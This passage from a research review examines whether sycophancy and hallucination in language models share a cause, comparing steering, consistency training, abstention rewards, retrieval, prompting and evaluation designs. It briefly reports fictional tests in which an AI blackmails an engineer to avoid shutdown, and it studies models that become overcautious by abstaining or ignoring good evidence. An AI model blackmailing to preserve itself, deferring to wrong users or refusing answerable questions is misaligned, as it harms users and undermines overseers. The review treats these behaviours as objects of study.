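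The two measures can even move in opposite directions. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial models on 12,165 yes-or-no questions from Chinese web searches. The models had to answer "Yes", "No" or "Uncertain". The table shows the percentage of each answer to neutral questions, without and with written reasoning.

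| Model | Right | Wrong | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus | 53.3 → 61.3 | 20.6 → 29.3 | 26.2 → 9.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 51.5 → 56.7 | 21.0 → 19.9 | 27.5 → 23.3 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite | 44.3 → 62.8 | 12.5 → 21.1 | 43.2 → 16.1 |

Reasoning made Doubao far more accurate but also raised the share of confident wrong answers by more than two-thirds. Measuring only accuracy would have missed that increase.

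### Steering against hallucination

Siu and colleagues steered three models (Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B) against hallucination and measured the effect on other behaviours, including sycophancy. They compared five steering methods, which differ in how they find a direction and in whether they remove it or add a multiple of it. For each method, they searched for the layer and strength that worked best, and rejected settings that changed replies to ordinary instructions too much.

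Siu and colleagues steered models separately against intrinsic hallucination (contradicting the supplied text) and extrinsic hallucination (making up facts). Steering could change intrinsic hallucination a lot. With one method, Llama handled 49% of validation items correctly, and 66% after the researchers dropped the limit on side effects and steered harder. Extrinsic hallucination barely changed in Gemma and Qwen. In Qwen, the five methods at their best settings scored between 13% and 14.5% on 200 validation questions, a difference of three questions.

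This is not surprising, because the direction came from contrasting right answers to questions drawn from Wikipedia with plausible wrong answers written by another model. Steering along such a direction may make a model more likely to give a right answer it has learned, but can't supply one it never learned. A contrast between inventing an answer and abstaining would have been closer to the Velmora problem. A judge model also scored each reply on whether it gave the correct answer, so a model that started saying "I don't know" may have got little credit for it.

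The treatment had a small effect on extrinsic hallucination, which limits what we can conclude about sycophancy from the experiment. If a treatment hardly changes its target, finding no change in sycophancy isn't evidence against a common cause.

The sycophancy measure is also quite different from a switch rate. It uses 110 prompts from DarkBench, a test for manipulative chatbot behaviour, and GPT-4o checks the replies for "even slight dishonesty in order to reinforce the user's echo chambers". One example is encouraging climate scepticism in someone who mentions having read sceptical articles in a conservative newspaper. The prompts have no neutral versions for comparison, and Siu and colleagues cut replies off after 64 tokens (roughly 50 words), which might be before the model corrects the user. They advise reading the DarkBench results as indicative trends.

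Side effects are measured as the root mean square of the changes in a group of behaviours, so improvements and harms both raise the score. Steering against hallucination produced a score of 4.2 points for four social behaviours: sycophancy, favouring the developer's own brand, posing as a person and encouraging users to stay. If only sycophancy had changed, a score of 4.2 would require a change of 8.4 points, so 8.4 is the upper limit for the typical change in sycophancy. Harmful changes made up 62% of the squared total, so the side effects were mixed but leaned towards making behaviour worse.

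Steering against social bias moved the same four behaviours by an average of 3.7 points, almost as much as steering against hallucination did, yet few people would conclude that social bias and sycophancy are the same failure. The hallucination result is therefore weak evidence that hallucination is specially connected to these behaviours, though the average could hide a connection with sycophancy alone.

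Siu and colleagues also removed the direction that makes models refuse harmful requests. This changed the social behaviours by 12.9 points, with 99% of the squared change for the worse, but changed hallucination by only 3.2 points. On the over-compliance view, a model that becomes readier to comply should also hallucinate more. Hallucination did get worse on balance, but scores on extrinsic hallucination were already too low to fall much further, which makes the contrast weaker evidence than it looks.

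In another of their experiments, which measured the two kinds of hallucination separately, two of the methods reduced intrinsic hallucination but increased extrinsic hallucination when used to improve Llama's moral judgements. A method that keeps a model closer to a document may therefore make it invent more when it has no document. A test that averaged the two kinds of hallucination could miss both changes.

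Turning down the H-Neurons had similarly mixed results, since models generally gave in less but Vaddi and Vaddi found no significant change in hallucination.

### How more abstention can look like more sycophancy

Retraining a model to say "I don't know" addresses invented answers more directly than steering it towards correct ones. The retraining can also make the model agree with mistaken users more often, even if it is no more deferential than before.

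Take the invented model from the beginning, which got 700 of 1,000 neutral questions right and 200 wrong, and abstained on 100. It adopted a mistaken user's answer on 20%, 45% and 60% of these groups respectively. Now suppose training turns 100 of the wrong answers into abstentions, and the three rates stay the same. Agreement with the mistaken user becomes

0.7 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.45 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.305, or 30.5%.

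It was 29% before. The model hallucinates half as often on neutral questions but scores worse for sycophancy, because more of its replies are now the kind it abandons most easily.

Training could also make the model too cautious. The last column of the table shows what would happen if training also turned 50 right answers into abstentions. The bottom row adds the questions on which the model kept its own wrong answer.

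| Out of 1,000 questions | Before | 100 wrong answers become abstentions | 50 right answers do too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers to neutral questions | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Adopts the mistaken user's answer | 290 | 305 | 325 |
| Abandons a right answer to do so | 140 | 140 | 130 |
| All false answers to the mistaken user | 400 | 360 | 380 |

In the last column, total agreement is higher than at the start, but overrides have fallen. Research teams could therefore disagree about whether the training made sycophancy worse or better, depending on which of the two they measured, even though the model's readiness to give way hasn't changed for any kind of question. Either way, a user who holds false beliefs is better off, because the model gives that user fewer false answers overall.

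The 60% rate is invented but plausible. When Liu and colleagues added a wrong belief to the questions, Qwen and Doubao, both with reasoning, switched to the user's answer on 56.1% and 39.8% of the questions they had marked "Uncertain". In the middle column, agreement falls below its original level only if the model adopts the user's answer on fewer than 52.5% of its abstentions. Training the model to keep saying "I don't know" under pressure could bring the rate below that threshold. At 30%, total agreement would fall to 24.5%.

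### Training a model to repeat its neutral answer

Training a model to answer as though the user had said nothing about their beliefs can reduce sycophancy. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) tests two ways of doing this on four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both start by pairing a neutral question with the same question from a user who prefers a wrong answer.

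The first method records the model's reply to the neutral question and trains the model to give that reply to the other prompt too. The second works on activations, and trains the model to reduce

average of (distance between activations with and without the opinion)².

It compares activations only over the text that both prompts end with, because training on more of the text made the models unstable. Irpan and colleagues first checked the idea on Gemma 2 2B without training, by copying activations from the neutral prompt into the prompt containing the user's wrong answer. The model then avoided that answer 86% of the time, up from 49%. Copying at one layer raised the rate only to 65%.

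Both kinds of training reduced sycophancy by similar amounts. Accuracy on unmodified MMLU questions did not fall, and the first method raised it by about two standard errors in the two 27-billion-parameter models, more than chance would usually produce. The models had trained on other question sets, so the reduction in sycophancy carried over to new questions.

How Irpan and colleagues chose their settings probably contributed to this result. They ranked learning rates by the harmonic mean of a model's resistance to sycophancy and its accuracy, which is low if either score is low. This is a sensible way to choose a model for use, but it filters out versions that training damaged more. Their sycophancy measure also counts mistakes the model would have made anyway, so a model that made fewer ordinary errors would appear less sycophantic.

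Accuracy on a multiple-choice test such as MMLU is almost no help in predicting whether the model would invent a capital for Velmora. The training teaches the model to repeat its neutral answer, whether that answer is right or wrong. This design suggests that a model that says "Port Elsin" when asked neutrally would learn to say the same to a user who thinks the capital is somewhere else.

If the training worked perfectly on the original invented model, it would go from agreeing with the mistaken user on 290 questions to agreeing on none. Its false answers to that user would fall from 400 to 200, but it would still give 200 false answers to neutral questions. It would also abstain on 100 questions despite the user's pressure, including the 60 where it used to give the user's answer. Those 60 answers fit the definitions of both hallucination and sycophancy, because the model asserted something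 false when it should have said it didn't know. Consistency training should therefore prevent hallucinations triggered by a user's claim, but not others.

This is close to what the override-and-gap view predicts, but it follows from the training method, so it can't show that the two failures are separate inside the model. Pandey's anti-sycophancy training is slightly better evidence that they are separate, because it barely changed a probe's ability to detect false statements, but Pandey didn't measure hallucination either.

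Irpan and colleagues also trained models on suitable answers from an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. These models did worse than models trained on their own neutral answers, except for one tie on sycophancy. The damage to ordinary accuracy may depend more on whose answers the model learns to copy than on reducing sycophancy.

### When resisting users means ignoring evidence

A model that never changes its answer would score perfectly on most tests of sycophancy. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures two kinds of changed answer. In what it calls unsupported yielding, the model abandons a right answer after the user suggests a wrong one by saying, "I think the answer is X. Are you sure?" In rational updating, the model corrects a wrong answer after it sees a note containing evidence, presented either as a reference or as something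 the user believes.

Four small models received three kinds of preference training. One taught the model to keep right answers under pressure, another to follow good evidence, and the third combined the two. The table shows the changes for Llama 3.1 8B in percentage points. PopQA covers obscure people and things, EX-FEVER covers fact-checking, and AQuA covers math problems.

| Training and questions | Abandons right answers | Corrects errors, reference note | Corrects errors, user's note | Neutral accuracy |
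|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resist pressure, TruthfulQA | −26.6 | +0.1 | −3.0 | +5.0 |
| Resist pressure, PopQA | −41.9 | +9.6 | +11.3 | +7.8 |
| Resist pressure, EX-FEVER | −32.9 | −53.7 | −48.9 | −7.1 |
| Resist pressure, AQuA | −25.9 | −18.3 | −53.2 | −5.7 |
| Combined, TruthfulQA | −20.8 | +11.9 | +11.9 | 0.0 |
| Combined, PopQA | −46.9 | +13.5 | +20.1 | +5.6 |
| Combined, EX-FEVER | −26.4 | +0.9 | +9.7 | +2.6 |
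| Combined, AQuA | +11.1 | +7.3 | −0.2 | +0.4 |

The problem is clearest on EX-FEVER. Before training, Llama abandoned about 91% of its right answers under pressure and corrected about 80% of its wrong ones when it saw a reference note. Training it to resist pressure lowered those rates to roughly 58% and 26%, so it still usually gave in to unsupported objections but now usually ignored good evidence too. These figures are approximate because Ma and colleagues measured the starting rates and the changes on different parts of the data.

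The model's accuracy fell by 7.1 points, so some of the fall in updating could come from a change in which questions it got wrong. If it corrected none of the newly wrong answers and corrected the others as often as before, the updating rate would have fallen by about 13 points, a quarter of the actual drop. Most of the drop must therefore come from the model responding less to evidence.

When a model reads a reference note and then repeats an answer that the note contradicts, it produces what Bang and colleagues define as an intrinsic hallucination. Some failures to update are harder to classify, because the model may have misunderstood the note, particularly on a maths problem. But on EX-FEVER, training against sycophancy probably made intrinsic hallucination much worse.

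The training didn't have this effect everywhere. On PopQA, the model became less sycophantic, better at using evidence and more accurate on neutral questions. Since PopQA asks about obscure facts, the rise in accuracy might mean that the model invented fewer answers, or that it guessed where it used to abstain. Ma and colleagues count any answer other than the right one as wrong, so their figures don't show which happened.

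On AQuA, training reduced the influence of the same note much more when it came from the user than when it came as a reference. The model seems to have learned to discount whatever the user said, including sound reasoning. Even before training, all four models corrected fewer errors on average when the user supplied the note, which is hard to explain by a general eagerness to please. The phrase "I think" may make evidence sound less certain.

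Training models to resist pressure reduced yielding in twelve combinations of model and question set, and Ma and colleagues report a trade-off in nine of them. Some of these effects are small, such as Llama's 3-point drop on TruthfulQA. The fourth model, Qwen3 8B, had seldom yielded before the training, which made it yield more often on all four question sets, by 4.5 to 17.4 points.

Ma and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the models. The neurons and attention heads behind the two kinds of changed answer overlapped substantially, and the steering directions pointed partly the same way. That could explain why it is hard to suppress one kind without the other, although any two behaviours that involve revising an earlier answer would be expected to overlap somewhat. Steering produced the same trade-off as retraining. When they removed the part the two directions shared and steered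 with the rest, they could reduce yielding a little more selectively on TruthfulQA, but the gains depended on the model.

The combined training suggests the trade-off can sometimes be avoided. On EX-FEVER, it reduced Llama's yielding by 26.4 points, most of the reduction achieved by training against pressure alone, without making the model worse at following evidence. But it didn't work on AQuA, and in the smaller Llama 3.2 3B it reduced updating from reference notes on EX-FEVER by 24.3 points. The shared parts may make selective training difficult in some models without making it impossible in all.

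### Making a model more deferential

If over-compliance causes both failures, making a model more sycophantic should make it hallucinate more. Ma and colleagues in effect ran the first half of a test of this prediction when they trained models only to follow evidence. As a side effect, Llama 3.1 8B yielded more often without supporting evidence on three question sets.

| Questions | Abandons right answers | Neutral accuracy |
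|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | +20.7 | −2.5 |
| AQuA | +11.7 | −0.4 |
| EX-FEVER | +4.2 | 0.0 |
| PopQA | −26.4 | +3.7 |

On TruthfulQA, the model abandoned far more correct answers under pressure, but its accuracy on neutral questions hardly fell. Switching off Pandey's shared heads in Gemma 2 2B had a similar effect.

Both results fit the view that sycophancy overrides knowledge, because the models became more deferential while most of their knowledge remained usable. They are weaker evidence against the over-compliance explanation, because a more compliant model might guess where it used to abstain, which would increase hallucination without lowering accuracy. To rule that out, researchers would have to count wrong answers and abstentions separately.

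### Telling a model not to agree

The simplest way to reduce sycophancy is to ask for less of it in the prompt. In one condition of the Chinese experiment, the user stated a belief and asked what the model thought. In another, the prompt reported the user's belief and told the model not to go along with it unless it was true. Liu and colleagues tested both conditions with right and wrong beliefs.

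When the user was wrong, the instruction reduced by up to 6.5 points the share of originally right answers that became wrong. But in DeepSeek and Doubao it increased the share that became "Uncertain", by up to 9.4 points in Doubao without reasoning. Overall, that model's wrong answers fell from 21.6% to 12.3% and its right answers from 42.1% to 37.8%, while its abstentions rose from 36.3% to 50%. The instruction made the model less likely to mislead a mistaken user, but also less likely to give that user the right answer.

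Qwen with reasoning did much better. Its correct answers rose from 56.1% to 63.3%, slightly above its 61.3% on neutral questions, while abstentions rose by less than one percentage point.

The extra uncertainty may not come from resisting the user. The prompt that told the model not to agree also gave rules for using each answer, including one to choose "Uncertain" if the model had too little confidence or reliable information. The ordinary prompt had no such rules. It also presented the belief in the user's own voice, whereas the other prompt described what "the user" had said. Any of these differences could have changed the answers.

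Liu and colleagues tested the instruction only when the user had stated a belief, so they didn't directly measure its effect on hallucination on neutral questions. We can estimate that effect from their results with right and wrong beliefs. A model that defers to users should make more errors when the user is wrong than when the user is right, and the gap between the two error rates measures how much the belief matters. Averaging the two rates roughly cancels the effect of the belief, so the average estimates how often the model confidently gives a wrong answer for other reasons. The table shows the gap and the average, in percentage points, without and with the instruction.

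| Model | Gap due to the user's belief | Average share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, no reasoning | 5.6 → 2.2 | 24.0 → 24.9 |
| Qwen, reasoning | 15.7 → 2.2 | 33.6 → 32.4 |
| DeepSeek, no reasoning | −0.5 → −0.5 | 22.4 → 16.1 |
| DeepSeek, reasoning | 8.4 → 5.4 | 22.7 → 20.1 |
| Doubao, no reasoning | 6.1 → 2.1 | 18.6 → 11.3 |
| Doubao, reasoning | 9.3 → 11.4 | 26.5 → 25.8 |

In Qwen with reasoning, the instruction removed most of the influence of the user's belief but hardly changed the average error rate. In DeepSeek without reasoning, the belief already had almost no net influence, yet the error rate fell by more than 6 points as the model abstained more. Doubao improved on both measures without reasoning, but not by much on either with reasoning.

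These results are hard to reconcile with a single tendency behind both failures, because one prompt could change either measure without changing the other. They fit a simpler explanation, that the prompt affected both how much weight the model gave the user's belief and how sure it had to be before answering. Requiring more certainty would reduce hallucination whether or not anyone had stated a belief. However, the averages only approximate results on neutral questions, since right and wrong beliefs may not have equal and opposite effects.

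Without reasoning, DeepSeek changed 12.1% of its right answers to wrong ones after the user stated a wrong belief, the highest rate of the three models. But it gave about as many wrong answers when the user's belief was right (22.6%) as when the belief was wrong (22.1%). Many of these changes may therefore have a cause other than sycophancy, such as the new wording of the prompt. Asking each neutral question twice in different words would show how many answers change when the user states no belief.

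Finally, when the user was right, the instruction lowered the share of right answers in all six settings, by between 1.1 and 10.2 points. Some of this drop occurs because a model that ignores users can't benefit from what they know. But Doubao without reasoning fell from 52.7% to 42.5%, below the 44.3% it had scored when the user expressed no belief. For that model, the instruction not only cancelled the user's influence but also made the model abstain on questions it could otherwise have answered correctly.

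## Choosing and testing a remedy

Developers need to know which kind of error a model is making before they choose a remedy, because a remedy that works for one kind may do nothing for another. They can learn a good deal about which kind it is by asking the model several versions of the same question.

### Six versions of a question

| Version | Example |
|---|---|
| Neutral | What is the capital of Australia? |
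| Wrong belief | I think it's Sydney. What is the capital of Australia? |
| Correct belief | I think it's Canberra. What is the capital of Australia? |
| Good evidence | A reliable extract that contradicts the model's answer |
| False premise | Why did Australia move its capital to Sydney? |
| Non-existent entity | What is the capital of Velmora? |

The tester asks the neutral version of the question about ten times in different wordings, tells the model that "I don't know" is acceptable, and counts right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Repetition exposes most lucky guesses. The wrong belief should be an answer the model hasn't already given.

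Seo and colleagues used the first three versions and counted how often a model abandoned a right answer after the user had stated that same answer. Deference can't explain such a change, so including the correct belief indicates how many answers change merely because the prompt did.

Prompts in which the user states a correct belief also help to identify missing knowledge. Suppose a model fails 100 neutral questions and is then asked each one twice more, once with the user suggesting the right answer and once with the user suggesting a wrong one. If it adopts the right answer 80 times and the wrong answer 78 times, it can hardly tell them apart. If it adopts the right answer 80 times and the wrong answer only 30 times, it has some relevant knowledge that it didn't use when asked neutrally.

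Testing how a model responds to good evidence against its answer is harder, because there is no real evidence against a correct answer, such as Canberra for the capital of Australia. One solution is to use facts that changed after the model's training, since the model may still be sure of the old answer when there is real evidence against it. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, collected 225 such facts, including the appointment of Enrique Lores to replace Alex Chriss as PayPal's chief executive in March 2026.

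The replies can then be matched to a likely problem and a remedy to try first.

| Pattern | Likely problem | Remedy to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Never right when asked neutrally, and no better at accepting right beliefs than wrong ones | Missing knowledge | Retrieval |
| Gives a different wrong answer each time, and names a capital for Velmora | Guessing | Grading that rewards abstention |
| Right in some wordings and wrong in others | Failed recall | Written reasoning or retrieval |
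| Reliably right when asked neutrally, but adopts the wrong belief | Overridden answer | Training for the same answer with and without the belief |
| Abstains when asked neutrally, but adopts the wrong belief | Deference where knowledge is missing | Training it to keep abstaining |
| Rejects the wrong belief when asked directly, but accepts it as a premise | Unchecked assumption | Rewriting the question |
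| Keeps its answer against a bare belief, but changes it for good evidence | None (reasonable updating) | None |

Missing knowledge and guessing often occur together, but they are separate problems, since a model can lack a fact and admit it. One model will usually show several of these patterns, so it makes more sense to sort the questions by pattern than to give the model a single diagnosis.

### Supplying the missing facts

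With retrieval, a model searches the web or a collection of documents and answers from what it finds. Retrieval is the only remedy in the table that gives the model facts it never learned.

Walters and colleagues gave six models the same ten search results for each changed fact, and ran one of the models both with and without written reasoning. Search raised accuracy at checking claims by 27 to 42 percentage points. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna answered 23% of open questions correctly without search. With search, it answered 92% correctly, excluding questions on which it abstained.

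Many of the remaining errors occurred when a model relied on snippets, the short extracts in a list of search results. When the model opened no page, 6.4% of answers were out of date, compared with 1.3% when it opened a page and cited it. To see whether access to the page was the problem, Walters and colleagues put the relevant page in the prompt for 50 outdated claims about sport. Google's Gemma 4 31B had endorsed 14 of the claims when it had to find the page itself, but endorsed none when given the page. Qwen3 8B still endorsed 8 of 49, down from 16.

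The PayPal case shows how an error of this kind can look like sycophancy. Luna was asked whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive. It ran one search that included his name, opened none of the 18 results and confirmed the claim. Luna agreed with a false statement in the prompt, but the statement had been true until a few months earlier, so its answer may have come from outdated training data. A search without the name might have found his successor.

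Retrieval also fails when the documents don't settle the question. *SoK* (2026), a survey of systems that plan their own searches, cites legal research tools that hallucinated up to 33% of the time despite having documents to draw on. Some passages were on the right topic but lacked the necessary fact, and some documents contradicted each other. If a system bases its next search on an invented claim, the error can grow.

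### Rewarding abstention

Kalai and colleagues proposed taking points off for wrong answers, and several groups have since trained models with rewards of this kind. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared three reward schemes in Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives its results, in percentages, on a set of real search-engine questions.

| Training | Right | Abstains | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the prompt invites abstention) | 38.7 | 6.0 | 55.3 |
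| 1 for a right answer, 0 otherwise | 56.3 | 0.0 | 43.7 |
| 1 for right, 0 for abstaining, −1 for wrong | 34.9 | 53.6 | 11.5 |
| KARL | 42.7 | 40.6 | 16.7 |

The fixed penalty in the third row made the model too cautious. During training, the model writes a group of replies to each question and learns to favour those that score above the group's average. Early on, many groups contain only wrong answers and abstentions, and the abstentions always score higher. The model therefore learns to abstain, even on questions it could have learned to answer. Once every reply in a group is an abstention, they all score the same and the model learns nothing more from that question. Gao, Huang and colleagues call this the "abstention trap". *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) derives the same kind of collapse mathematically and presents it as a caveat to Kalai and colleagues'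 proposal.

KARL changes the reward from question to question to avoid the trap. If any reply in the group is right, right answers earn 1 and everything else loses 1. If none is right, abstaining earns 1 and a wrong answer loses 1. An earlier stage of training uses plain right-or-wrong rewards for part of the data, which lets the model improve its recall before it learns when to abstain.

Which scheme is best depends on the cost of an error. If a right answer is worth 1 point and a wrong one costs c, the score per 100 questions is

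number right − c × number wrong.

By this measure, the model trained to guess is best when c is below about 0.5, KARL is best between 0.5 and 1.5, and the fixed penalty is best above 1.5. In Kalai and colleagues' terms, a c of 1.5 means that a model should answer only if it is more than 60% sure. A medical service might therefore prefer the fixed penalty, even though it looks too cautious for a quiz.

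KARL's test of knowledge is also lenient. If the group contains even one lucky guess, KARL treats the question as one the model can answer and penalises abstaining as heavily as a wrong answer.

*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) uses a graded reward for models that search. Before this training begins, the method estimates p, the model's chance of answering a question correctly. A right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0 and abstaining earns 1 − p, with an adjustment if the model starts to abstain too much or too little. Without the adjustment, answering has the higher expected reward only when p is above one half. If p is 20%, for example, the expected reward is 0.2 for answering and 0.8 for abstaining. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026) found that moderate rewards for abstaining reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

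The benchmarks in *KARL* contain no mistaken users. This omission matters because a model that abstains more often can also agree with mistaken users more often, as the earlier calculation showed.

### Keeping the user's opinion out of the answer

A model that overrides a right answer already has the fact it needs, so consistency training is the natural remedy. Irpan and colleagues also tried preference training on the same material, with the neutral reply preferred and the swayed reply rejected. It was extremely effective in the smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, but did worst of all the methods in Gemini 2.5 Flash. A result from a small model is therefore a poor guide to choosing a method for a large one.

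The order of training probably matters too, because consistency training copies neutral answers whether they are right or wrong. If a model learns to abstain first, consistency training should then teach it to keep abstaining when a user suggests an answer. If consistency training comes first, it will teach the model to repeat its guesses, which a later stage will have to undo.

A developer can also remove the user's opinion from the prompt without retraining the model. One step rewrites "I think it's Sydney, what's the capital of Australia?" as "What is the capital of Australia?", and the model answers the rewritten question. A later step compares the answer with what the user said and writes the reply. The same method could turn "Why do cats shed their feathers in spring?" into "Do cats have feathers?", which would expose the false premise.

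The closest evidence for rewriting prompts neutrally comes from Irpan and colleagues, who greatly reduced sycophancy by copying activations from a neutral prompt. But replacing the model's internal processing of a prompt is more thorough than rewording it. The rewriting step could keep the user's suggestion, as in "Is Sydney the capital of Australia?", or delete too much. If the user has quoted a recent report, the rewritten question must keep the quotation and its source, or the model will lose evidence that should change its answer. The final step reintroduces the user's opinion, so it could bring the sycophancy back.

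### Trusting documents and resisting them

Retrieval works only if the model relies on the retrieved text even when it contradicts what the model learned in training. But a model that always does this will also repeat what a forged or mistaken document says. Training it to reject false documents can make it reject true ones too. A page naming PayPal's new chief executive and a page naming an invented one look much alike to the model, because both contradict what it learned in training.

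Suppose pages from a reliable news site contradict a model's memory in 100 cases, and pages from an open forum contradict it in another 100. The news site is right in 90 of its cases and the forum in 20. Whenever the page is wrong, the model's memory is right.

| Policy | Right on news site | Right on forum | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow the page | 90 | 20 | 55% |
| Always follow memory | 10 | 80 | 45% |
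| Follow the news site but not the forum | 90 | 80 | 85% |

Training only on false passages would reward the second policy, and training only on corrections would reward the first. To learn the third, a model needs examples of both, with dates and sources that help distinguish them. It also needs to separate questions about what a document says from questions about what is true, a distinction that determined how researchers scored FaithEval. Ma and colleagues tried combined training that rewarded both resisting pressure and following evidence, and their results suggest that some models can learn to do both.

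Walters and colleagues studied how models handle the conflict internally, using prompts about footballers who had changed clubs. Each prompt stated the player's old club, and one version added a current page naming the new one. When Qwen3 8B gave the old club despite having the page, the new club was ahead early in the upper layers, but the old one overtook it in the final layers. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b showed the same reversal. In Gemma 4 31B, the old club stayed ahead throughout.

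This looks like memory overriding a document, but the old club also appeared in the prompt as a stated fact. The models may have been deferring to that statement, much as they defer to a mistaken user. Walters and colleagues observed the reversal but didn't intervene to find its cause. Testing the same prompt without any mention of the old club would help separate the two explanations.

### One broad remedy or several narrow ones

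Matching a remedy to each pattern takes a lot of work, so developers might prefer to train a model to be honest in general. An honest model would presumably correct mistaken users, admit ignorance and say when a document looks wrong. This approach is most appealing if models already detect many of their errors but fail to act on them, as Pandey's work on sycophancy and Ferrando and colleagues' work on unknown entities suggest.

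In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) give the best reason to think that broad training can work. They studied fictional tests in which an AI could behave badly to reach a goal, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting very similar temptations reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%. Training it on examples in which the assistant also reasoned about its values reduced misconduct to about 3%.

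They then trained the model on conversations in which Claude advised a user facing an ethical dilemma. This did as well on the tests as the largest set of close imitations, with about a twenty-eighth as much text, and the model also behaved better in a broader audit. The quality of the advice was crucial. When Claude didn't rewrite its replies to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how it should behave), the trained model's misconduct rate was 19%.

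Lindsey (2026), writing for another Anthropic team seven months later in *Interpretability team priorities update*, is less encouraging. He says alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues also found that the most obvious training improved results on the test but not on the wider audit. They differ mainly in how much reason they give developers to expect that the next attempt will work beyond the test.

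Neither work tests whether one kind of training reduces both factual sycophancy and hallucination. Kutasov and colleagues did test for hallucination, but only about Claude's own constitution, and found that training on documents about the constitution worked better than training on chats with the same content. They suggest that the chats may have taught the model that the assistant makes things up when asked about the subject. If so, developers who use question-and-answer examples to fill gaps in a model's knowledge could instead encourage it to guess.

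Broad training in honesty also can't supply facts a model lacks, such as where a scientist studied. It could get the model to answer "I don't know", provided the model can detect that it lacks the fact. To measure how much this training helps, an experiment could train a model on honest advice that contains no factual quizzes, then test it on all six versions of each question. If the model agreed with fewer wrong beliefs and also invented fewer answers, that would be some of the best evidence yet that sycophancy and hallucination share a cause.

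Narrow remedies have a stronger record for now. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude, working as an automated researcher, had found training methods to reduce ten alignment failures, including sycophancy and deception, one at a time. The methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the failure, and also worked on tests that Claude hadn't seen during the research. For sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods trained a model on its own non-sycophantic answers, which is close to what Irpan and colleagues did. But Anthropic rejected a method only if it damaged one of a limited set of abilities chosen in advance, and acknowledges that the accepted methods may have damaged other abilities.

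### Losses that a single score can hide

Such damage can easily go unnoticed when a prompt tells a model to put accuracy first. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, tested eight recent models in conversations with a simulated user who sent five messages and reacted to the replies. They scored sycophancy separately from validation, meaning whether the model acknowledged what the user had said about their feelings and circumstances. For example, if a user feels humiliated for believing the earth is flat, the model should say that the earth is round, but it can also acknowledge the humiliation. The table gives the percentage of conversations that failed on each measure for two of the models.

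| Model and failure | Ordinary prompt | Accuracy prompt | Balanced prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, sycophancy | 64.4 | 7.4 | 24.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, validation | 5.5 | 41.8 | 0.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra, sycophancy | 27.4 | 3.1 | 8.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra, validation | 0.9 | 15.5 | 0.9 or less |

The accuracy prompt reduced sycophancy in all eight models, by 24 to 57 points, but validation failures also rose in all eight, significantly in five. A test of sycophancy alone would have shown only the improvement. The balanced prompt, which also asked for proportionate warmth, avoided most of the rise in validation failures in the four models tested with it. But Pulipaka and colleagues tuned it by hand against their own scoring rules, so it may do less well elsewhere.

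They also scored whether models changed their position when the user produced good evidence, and no model ever failed this test. Either the accuracy prompt didn't make models resist good evidence, or the scenarios were too easy to reveal that it did. Ma and colleagues found large losses in smaller models trained to resist pressure, so harder cases would be worth adding. FIGS doesn't measure hallucination.

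An evaluation of a remedy for either failure should therefore report several results side by side, before and after the change:

| Test | What to report |
|---|---|
| Neutral questions | Right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, separately |
| Wrong beliefs | How often the model adopts them, split by whether its neutral reply was right, wrong or an abstention |
| Correct beliefs | Errors corrected, and right answers abandoned anyway |
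| Good evidence | Errors corrected, split by whether the user or a reference supplied it |
| Documents | Results for true and false ones, separately |
| False premises | How often the model corrects those it knows to be false |
| Non-existent entities | Invented answers, alongside needless abstentions about real entities |
| Personal conversations | Failures to acknowledge what the user shared |

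The report should also include the exact prompts, because a change in format between the before and after tests could look like the effect of a remedy. Walters and colleagues found that requiring a final verdict in a fixed format, usually with "cannot verify" as an option, reduced Luna's endorsement of false claims by 17.5 points.

Developers should also decide in advance how large a loss they would accept on each measure, and test enough questions to detect it. If a model invents answers to 20% of questions about non-existent entities, a test with 100 such questions has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. A sycophancy remedy could raise the true rate to 25% and the test would probably show no significant change. With 1,600 questions, the margin shrinks to 2 points.
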